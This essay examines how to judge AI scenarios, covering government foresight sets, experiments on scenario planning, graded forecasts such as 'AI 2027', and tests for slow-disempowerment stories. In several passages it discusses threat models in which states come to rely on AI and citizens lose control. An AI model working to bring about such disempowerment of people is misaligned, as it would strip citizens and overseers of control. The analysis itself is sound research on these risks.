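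In a variant of the tax-base example, the scenario Big Tech Power Grab has the state depend on technology companies as lenders rather than as taxpayers. In the early 2040s, the companies buy large amounts of European governments' debt and so gain control over their budgets. The scenario doesn't explain how owning the debt gives them this control, since the owner of an ordinary government bond can't demand early repayment. The companies' power would come mainly from selling their bonds or refusing to buy new ones, and a government with other willing lenders could ignore the threat. An analyst studying this path should therefore ask how much of each year's new borrowing the companies finance, and who could replace them.

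In the European scenarios, society's response affects what happens, whereas the British rules exclude the government's part in that response. In Citizen Pushback, people prevent both the rule of experts and the corporate takeover. Protests in the late 2030s fail, some people leave to form self-governing communities, and national governments begin to win back their trust in the 2040s. Democracy survives, but unevenly across Europe.

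Dujardin and colleagues don't say which conditions make resistance succeed in one future and fail in another, but their stories suggest one. People in Citizen Pushback find cities unaffordable and feel that nobody listens to them, while people governed by the experts are content with their public services for years. If that is the difference, people would find it harder to resist losing influence when their public services are good.

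A version of the problem appears even in AI-Facilitated Direct Democracy, the scenario with the most participation. Citizens receive requests to vote every day, and many can't keep up, so they automate their votes or delegate them to someone else. As a result, they may use less of their formal power than today's voters do, even though they have more of it.

Dujardin and colleagues say their scenarios are extremes rather than probable futures. This makes them less useful for testing policy, since a safeguard that fails against a corporate state might work well against a company with somewhat too much influence. The officials justify the scenarios as a way to start a discussion. EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026) argues that measures which seem to solve one problem can create others if policymakers don't understand the underlying causes.

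### What officials did with the scenarios

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across the British government have used the 2023 scenarios. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, contributed to workshops for the 2026 set. Their participation shows interest, but it doesn't show that anyone later changed a plan.

The office describes only one case in detail, from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the three scenarios with the most capable AI. They stopped treating capability as a variable because they thought the important question was how the country would use and govern advanced AI. They also extended each scenario further into the future. They then compared the effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators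 and academics, among others, to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

When the department adapted the scenarios, it removed both features that favour shocks. A finance ministry could do the same by assuming that AI does most office work and varying how the state raises revenue. The department's published list of topics doesn't include whether a doctor or patient could overrule an AI decision, though that might come up under patients' experience. The account explains how officials adapted the scenarios and reports no resulting change in health policy.

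The European team was still developing its policy workshops when it published the European Commission's *Futures of EU democracy* scenarios. Follow-up material under the same title states the slow risk more directly than the British or OECD summaries do: "A government that provides excellent services can still be democratically poor." It adds that people need to be able to question and change the system itself. An official could test for this by asking how a citizen would get each new AI service changed.

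The web page for the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes the paper as a contribution to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British scenarios also appear to draw on the paper. Take-Off repeats, almost word for word, a statement about what robots can do in the OECD's fastest trajectory, and the Government Office for Science thanks Hobbs among other outside experts. The OECD and British reports are therefore not independent evidence where they agree about AI's future.

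## What tests of scenario work have found

Officials' use of AI scenarios doesn't show that scenarios improve decisions. Some researchers have tested whether they do by running experiments on people who use scenarios. Others have marked the claims in old AI scenarios right or wrong.

### Experiments on people who use scenarios

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students.

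Two of the three tests measured confidence, and they reached opposite results. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts five decades ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

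The 1996 study is the most relevant to slow AI risks because of its long horizon. Its discouraging result fits Tetlock's finding that imagining detailed futures inflates the probabilities experts assign. But neither study tested accuracy, and nobody can score a 50-year forecast from 1996 until the 2040s.

The third experiment, in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested framing bias in 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same option is worded differently. For example, a minister might support an AI tax that "pays for pensions" but oppose one that "makes pensions depend on AI companies". Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

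Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals in three workshops on American freight transport. Public agencies chose investments they were considering, such as roads, rail lines and ports, and invited executives, officials and academics to assess them over a 30-year horizon. Each workshop used three or four scenarios, and the researchers randomly assigned 10 to 15 participants to each scenario. Participants gave their recommendations and said how confident they were in them before the workshop, after discussing their own scenario, and after hearing about the others.

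In the first workshop, participants changed 55% of 343 judgements in some way, and the number in favour of investing fell from 274 to 249. In the second, they changed 69% of 285 judgements. Overall confidence hardly changed, averaging 81.1% before and 81.4% after in the second workshop. These judgements came from a few dozen people who each assessed up to 16 investments, so they carry less information than the same number of independent judgements would.

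The participants became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in their own scenario, and less favourable if it didn't. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible options. The first result is a concern for anyone who reads only one scenario. Officials who spent a morning on the tax-base example would probably favour a reserve more than before, although they would have learned nothing about how likely that future was.

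The workshops had no control group of experts who met for a day without scenarios, so ordinary discussion could explain some of the changes. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a 2016 article by three of the same researchers, covers only one use of scenarios and doesn't test whether repeated practice leads to better long-term decisions. A 2001 study by other researchers found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but stronger companies may be more likely to pay for planning.

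A later paper, *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), measured what people did in a business game of several rounds, in which they had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Analysing several scenarios helped participants switch, mainly by increasing their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Because the game was designed to reward switching, a method that made people restless would do well in it, but could do harm in a country whose existing institutions were coping.

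The person who runs a workshop can also affect its results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing participants real but one-sided views of the business world dramatically changed the futures they then described. Two ministries could therefore run the same exercise on AI and reach different conclusions because their opening speakers differed.

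### How a 2021 scenario turned out

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He later led *AI 2027*, which used much the same method.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, says "He got it all right" and then notes several exceptions. The grades don't support the first statement.

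The essay's predictions are still impressive for 2021. The correct ones include the approximate computing power of the largest training run in 2024, and AI revenue high enough to repay training costs within about a year. But the evaluator spent roughly an hour grading them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. People also remember the essay partly because it did well. Other scenarios from 2021 may have failed without anyone grading them.

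### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is a fairer test in that respect because many people were following it before they knew the results, but its own authors have done most of the detailed grading.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity grew with how fast it grew in the scenario. In February 2026 it put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average over categories, used because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but the scenario came out in April 2025, so some of them were made only a few months ahead.

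Even a numerical prediction can be hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025. Its authors reported that the best model, Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, gave the same model's score as 80% and described the prediction as remarkably close.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put one central measure five months ahead of the story. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor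 of 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

In February, a closely related measure was among the furthest behind. The blog Second Thoughts called it the most important part of the forecast, and the forecasters replied there that it looked so bad mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. Anyone judging the scenario's main claim in February would have reached nearly the opposite verdict from someone judging it in November. The November figure covers a single company, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

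The scenario writers' errors on technology also look small compared with other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

### Technical hits and political misses

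The table separates some of the predictions by subject. "2021" refers to *What 2026 Looks Like*.

| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and later act as agents (2021) | Right |
| Technology | Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| Use | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 (2021) | More than a billion |
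| Revenue | The leading company earns $18 billion a year in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion |
| Politics | AI propaganda surges (2021) | Apparently less than expected |
| Politics | The internet splits along ideological lines (2021) | It didn't |
| Politics | China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Its companies still compete |
| Public opinion | AI becomes much more important to the public (*AI 2027*) | No rise in the survey chosen to measure it |

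The newest grading, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 1 December 2026), finds that in both scenarios the technical forecasts mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another AI narrative, marks three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and the error weakens the narrative's argument about geopolitics.

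Both scenarios were fairly accurate about two social outcomes, how many people would use AI and what they would pay for it. The social predictions that failed were about how governments, political parties and the public would respond, which matters most for slow disempowerment.

Nardo argues that forecasters predicted AI's abilities well by taking steady growth trends seriously, but that this doesn't work for politics. Kokotajlo's own explanation supports this. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left. His essay assumed that this would continue and that conservatives would build a separate internet in response. Instead, several companies became neutral or changed sides. Political trends may be harder to extend than technical ones because people who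 dislike them try to reverse them.

The propaganda prediction is also hard to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that the people who run the bots don't publish their data, so AI propaganda might be as influential as the essay predicted without anyone realising, or it might hardly matter. A reader replied that the prediction had come true in a less visible form, through flattering chatbots and feeds that shape people's choices. Almost any evidence can be made to fit a claim that AI is slowly changing what people believe in this way, unless the author says beforehand what would count against it.

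### When a scenario changes the future

A scenario that doesn't come true may still have succeeded, because a warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. A prediction can also help to cause what it describes, as when rumours of a bank's failure start a run on the bank. Knowing whether an outcome happened is therefore not enough to judge a published scenario.

| | The outcome happens | The outcome doesn't happen |
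|---|---|---|
| **Nobody acted on the scenario** | The scenario was right | The scenario was wrong |
| **People acted on it** | They helped to cause it, or failed to stop it | They prevented it, or it was never going to happen |

Authors whose warnings don't come true will be tempted to claim that they prevented the outcome. Kokotajlo discussed slow institutions and changing politics rather than claiming this about his propaganda prediction, so the prediction seems to have been an ordinary mistake.

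Critics of *AI 2027* fear that the scenario encourages the race it warns about. In the story, a Chinese company is about six months behind its American rival, and China steals the American company's best system. An American official could conclude from the scenario that the United States must move faster, and a Chinese official could conclude the same about China. If each country then sped up because it expected the other to, the scenario would have helped cause the race it describes.

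Kokotajlo and colleagues state on the scenario's front page that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also wrote the hopeful "slowdown" ending and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They cited the danger of Chinese theft as a reason to pause, though others could use it to argue for racing.

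This reply shows what Kokotajlo and colleagues want, but it doesn't address the criticism, which is about what their readers do. A better defence is that the race had begun before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario can't have started it, though it could still have intensified it. By then, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Researchers could test this by randomly giving officials the race ending, the slowdown ending or an unrelated document, then asking how much they would spend on faster AI development and whether they would support a treaty with China. The freight workshops give some reason to expect the groups' answers to differ, since experts there moved towards investments that suited the scenario they had read.

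Historical records would also help. A budget request that cited *AI 2027* to justify faster development would support the critics, while a treaty proposal that cited it would support the authors. Dates matter because a scenario can't have caused an earlier decision. To tell a successful warning from a mistake, authors could list in advance the actions that would prevent the outcome. If the outcome didn't happen and nobody had taken any of those actions, the scenario was probably wrong.

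Forecasters can also avoid part of the problem by making their forecasts conditional. Since August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and its successors have predicted what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If people deliberately slowed AI down, the forecast would not count as wrong, but it could not be scored either. That is reasonable for a forecast about technology, but it would make a forecast about gradual disempowerment useless, because such a forecast needs to predict whether people can still slow AI down.

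### No test covers decades

No comparable test exists for a slow scenario. Even for AGI, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable. The longest-range comparison in these gradings uses predictions by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which looked 36 years ahead on average. An earlier review gave them 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, while *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gives Kokotajlo 1.43 for claims one to three years ahead. The evaluator admits that the different horizons make this comparison unfair, and scores for two people can't show how quickly accuracy declines as predictions look further ahead.

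The good record of technical forecasts supports only a small part of the tax-base example. Only the first of its eight steps, in which AI takes over most office work, is mainly about what AI can do. The other seven depend on wages, parliaments, voters and budgets, so the fact that *AI 2027* was roughly right about coding is not a good reason to trust the whole story.

Grading by pace would not work well either, because it assumes that the country is heading for the story's end-state. If events moved at 65% of the pace of a story that runs from 2026 to 2050, that assumption would put the end-state in about 2063. But the early data may fit several endings equally well, as with *The Limits to Growth*.

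The effects of publication would be even harder to trace over decades. Suppose citizens still control their governments in 2050. A scenario from 2026 might have persuaded parliaments to build reserves, or an unrelated recession might have made them cautious. There would also have been several elections and probably a few generations of AI policy by then, and every country would have received the warning, so none could serve as a comparison.

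The experiments can still inform how officials use such scenarios now. Since a single scenario seems to make people favour the policies that suit it, a finance ministry could pair the tax-base example with a story in which institutions cope equally well with automation. It could randomise which story each official reads first and record their views on the reserve before and after each one. If support for the reserve rose after the tax-base story and fell after the other, the minister would know how much of that support came from reading the stories.

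## How to judge a scenario that may never resolve

A finance minister who reads the tax-base example this year can't wait until 2050 to judge whether it was useful, and even then people may disagree about whether citizens have lost their influence. The minister can judge the scenario only by how it is built and by what happens in the next few years. Published criteria mostly cover how it is built.

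### What the published criteria check

WikiEducator's *Scenario planning for educators* summarises five criteria that the planner Ian Wilson proposed in 1998. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could conceivably happen, and internally consistent. It should help people make decisions and challenge what their organisation already believes. It should differ in structure from the other scenarios in its set. A 2013 review by Amer, Daim and Jetter collects similar lists. Önkal and Dhami, in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, rated scenarios about migration on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, writes that such lists have circulated for decades without general agreement and that many define their terms weakly.

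Wilson's five criteria don't require evidence that a scenario will happen, so a good short story can meet all of them. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) does, though Forster offered no such evidence. In the story, people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide machine feeds them, entertains them and carries their conversations. Nobody understands the whole machine any more. When it starts to fail, people complain about each defect and then get used to it, until the machine stops and they die. The plot is consistent, and much of it seems more plausible now than in 1909. The story challenges the belief that comfort is safe, and an official could use it to argue for manual backups. It also differs in structure from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where a ruling party seeks power on purpose.

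Two of the criteria also conflict. According to *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023), people use scenarios more when they find them more plausible. A scenario that challenges an organisation's beliefs may therefore go unused.

The criteria are still useful for finding poor work. Kosow describes how Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler re-examined the IPCC's emissions storylines and found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set omitted several fully consistent scenarios. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, graded 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic and found that most of the reported processes fell towards the lower end of quality.

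But a consistency check only compares the parts of a story with one another. Kosow regards it as a substitute for empirical validation, which scenarios can't have. It is a weak substitute, because claims can be consistent and all be false. Agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy either. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, developed a way to score crisis scenarios and checked whether different raters gave similar scores, but two careful raters could agree that Forster's story is excellent even if its claims are false. The COVID-19 scenarios offer a better check, because researchers could see whether the scenarios with higher grades came closer to what later happened.

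### Six harder tests

Six further tests are harder for an author to meet. A scenario that fails them can still come true, so they measure how much reason a reader has to take the scenario seriously.

A scenario's author should state every causal step and support each one with separate evidence. In the tax-base example, tax records can show that income tax revenue falls when wages fall, but only the history of states can show whether governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. If oil states are the evidence for three steps, one good argument against the comparison with oil states removes the support for all three. Without outside evidence, readers may accept a step just because vivid detail makes it seem likely.

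The author should also identify what is most likely to stop the process and explain why it doesn't. People who lose influence over 25 years have plenty of time to object, but slow scenarios often leave out the balancing loops their objections would create. An author who ignores elections, for example, has shown how the process might start but not why voters wouldn't stop it.

A scenario should imply something observable within a few years that a rival scenario doesn't imply. "AI will spread through government" doesn't distinguish between scenarios, because nearly every account of the 2030s includes it.

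Changing a key assumption in a scenario should change its ending. If it doesn't, the assumption doesn't explain the ending, and the author may have chosen the ending first. Sahoo's model of declining institutions fails this test because its equation allows no other ending. A scenario can also fail for a legitimate reason, if many routes lead to the same outcome, but then the author should describe those routes and name an assumption that would block them all.

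A second team with the same inputs should reach a similar result. If it doesn't, the ending probably came from the writers rather than the inputs. Kosow doubts that strict reproducibility suits scenarios, but two teams could at least agree on the decisive step. The second team can check this only if the first publishes its assumptions, including its guesses, mistakes and abandoned ideas. Kosow reports that researchers widely recommend such disclosure but rarely achieve it. Computer models don't solve this problem, because modellers often document only some of the hundreds of assumptions they make.

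The scenario should also alter a decision. If a minister would save half the revenue from an AI tax under either of two rival scenarios, the minister can act without knowing which is right. This test is dangerous on its own because a false scenario can alter decisions too, so it should count only for scenarios that do reasonably well on the other tests.

### Evidence about a story with no ending

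Analysts can compare rival stories as they compare indicators, by asking how likely each makes an observation. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the comparison:

likelihood ratio = P(observation given story A) / P(observation given story B)

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Two stories about Britain in 2050 both begin with AI replacing most office work. In the first, the Treasury taxes AI profits and comes to depend on them, as in the tax-base example. In the second, which borrows from the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, most AI profits go abroad and the Treasury grows poorer. Suppose company taxes supply a larger share of British tax revenue in 2031 than in 2026. The table uses invented probabilities and includes the possibility that neither story is right.

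| Story | Probability before | Chance of the observation | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain depends on taxing AI profits | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| AI profits go abroad | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Neither | 70% | 50% | 76% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives 0.07, 0.04 and 0.35, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each product by 0.46 gives the last column. The likelihood ratio between the first two stories is 3.5 (70 / 20), so the odds of the first against the second rise from 1:2 to 7:4.

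The first story is now more probable than its rival, but its own probability has risen only from 10% to 15%. Someone who considered only the two stories would have raised the first story's probability from 33% to 64% on the same evidence. If the share had not risen, the first story's probability would have fallen to about 6%.

This method also suits authors who refuse to say how likely their scenario is. They only need to say how likely an observation would be if the scenario were true, and readers can supply their own starting probabilities. Authors should commit to their figures in advance.

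The stories must also exclude each other, but published scenarios often overlap. The Government Office for Science says the real future will include elements of all its scenarios and could move from one to another. A country might lose AI profits overseas in the 2030s and then tax them successfully in the 2040s. An analyst would first have to make both stories more specific, for instance by stating where most revenue comes from in 2050.

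The tax figures for 2031 would help show who collects the money, but not whether a state that lived on AI profits would ignore its citizens. Evidence on that link has to come from elsewhere. If company tax revenue rose sharply in several countries and their governments still gave way to voters as often as before, the British scenario would become less likely, even though nothing had changed in Britain.

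### Two scenarios compared

Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state and the Transformation Economy scenario share several early steps, including a fall in revenue from taxes on work, but then they differ. In the first, politicians still nominally decide, but they increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all the AI market, and only half the workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

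| Test | Kulveit and colleagues on the state | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps stated, with separate support | Partly: the steps are clear, but evidence for the main link is mixed | Partly: the economic steps are clear, but their combination rests on judgement |
| Explains why opposing forces fail | Mostly: takes up several, though elections only briefly | No: leaves out British government action |
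| Early observations that a rival doesn't share | No: suggests measures without thresholds or dates | Yes: several by 2030 |
| A key assumption changes the ending | Partly: most remedies lead back to the same ending | Partly: too many assumptions change at once |
| A second team would reach it | Untested, and a similar argument ended differently | Untested, and experts' choices shaped the set |
| Alters a decision | Yes, but one recommendation sits badly with the story | Yes, about how to tax AI |

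Kulveit and colleagues support the main link, between a state's needs and its responsiveness, by citing the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people. They add that the need for education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Singapore is a difficult case for this view because its economy depends on highly skilled people, yet the same party has governed since 1959. They also cite Agustina Paglayan, who argues that rulers expanded schooling after outbreaks of mass violence to make people more obedient. Her argument supports the claim that rulers needed people's cooperation, but not the claim that this need made rulers responsive.

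Kulveit and colleagues discuss what might stop the process better than most slow scenarios do. They doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct one another, and point out that tobacco companies used their money to influence policy and public attitudes for decades. They expect surveillance to weaken protest, and competition between countries to weaken national limits on AI. They explain less fully why voters wouldn't act while they still had influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes uneven diffusion, which also counts against their claim that disempowerment would be global, but matters less to a scenario about one country.

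Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting political disempowerment early by tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in lawmaking, courts and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Tax codes were growing long before modern AI, so more complex laws would be about equally likely whether or not citizens were losing influence (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The influence of democratic mechanisms is much closer to the harm, but Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it.

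Transformation Economy is easier to check. In this scenario, by 2030 unemployment has reached recession levels and AI models that anyone can download are about 18 months behind the best ones. The Government Office for Science also provides a good comparison in Augmented Growth, where AI is equally capable but unemployment stays stable and the downloadable models have partly caught up. A reader in 2030 could tell which scenario was closer to what happened, although the office leaves users to choose what to measure.

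The same pair is less helpful for working out which assumption matters, because every driver except capability has a different score in each. A reader can't tell whether unemployment rises because of market concentration, faster adoption or weaker international cooperation. A third version that changed only one of these would be more informative.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that several remedies could backfire. They argue that state payments create dependence, that a state which regulates culture to protect people gains power over what they believe, and that giving citizens more direct power over the state would expose it to harmful changes in culture. All of this could be true, but it makes a risk with many routes hard to distinguish from an argument that can fit any fact. The scenario would end differently if institutions could stay responsive to people without needing them, so evidence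 on that point is worth more than further examples of remedies going wrong.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, is the closest thing to a second team. He also expects gradual automation to produce an economy that can run without people, but he puts a 50% chance on people ceding control in a way that ends in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues treat extinction as possible, but their account of the state ends with citizens still alive and the government ignoring or oppressing them. Critch didn't work from the same inputs, so the difference is only weak evidence that a scenario's ending depends on who writes it.

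The two scenarios could change tax policy in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, although they also warn about states that depend on that revenue and describe measures that limit AI's influence as mostly stopgaps. A minister who took their story seriously might still introduce the tax but save much of the proceeds. A minister who expected Transformation Economy would worry that a tax on profits would raise too little, and might tax the use of AI in Britain instead. The choice between these policies depends partly on where the profits go, so the company tax figures for 2031 would help both ministers.

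### Must a useful scenario have evidence behind it?

Many practitioners would say these tests miss the point because scenarios exist to change how planners see the world, as Wack said at Shell. A fire drill can be useful without predicting a fire. The Government Office for Science says that getting value from scenarios requires some suspension of disbelief. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues also defend separate quality criteria for knowledge about the future, which can depend on its purpose.

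A scenario that turns out to be false can still be good preparation. Researchers can test whether the exercise helps planners notice change without waiting to see what happens in 2050, just as people who run a fire drill can time how quickly a building empties without waiting for a fire.

The practitioners' own account also relies on some of the harder tests. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways scenarios could prepare people. Planners could recognise from early indicators which scenario they are in and respond quickly, which works only if the scenarios imply different early observations. They could also find features common to all the scenarios and rely on them, but this is risky because a common feature may come from the rules the authors set. For example, all five of the British government's scenarios show it taking no action, but officials should not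 plan on that basis.

The benefit of scenario work is hard to measure in real organisations. Gall and colleagues give three reasons. Over long periods, too much else happens for anyone to trace a change to the scenarios. Consultants do much of the work and keep it confidential. Staff leave and take what they learned with them. Some studies found that participants' abilities or perceptions improved after workshops, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise may feel more able without being so. The European Environment Agency, itself a user of scenarios, commissioned *Looking back on looking forward*, a review by Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues of the literature that evaluates scenario work. The few controlled experiments give mixed results, and none tests whether people notice a slow decline.

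Researchers could test whether a scenario improves judgement without waiting for real events to unfold. They would give officials 25 annual reports on an invented country, covering its revenue, court rulings, protests and policy changes. In half of the countries, citizens would slowly lose influence, while in the rest the same indicators would fluctuate without a trend. Half of the officials would first read the tax-base scenario, and the others would read an equally long essay with the same facts but no story. If the scenario's readers noticed the decline earlier than the essay's readers, say in year 9 instead of year 14, and raised no more false alarms, that would be good evidence that the scenario had improved their judgement. If they raised the alarm earlier in both kinds of country, the scenario would only have made them more suspicious.
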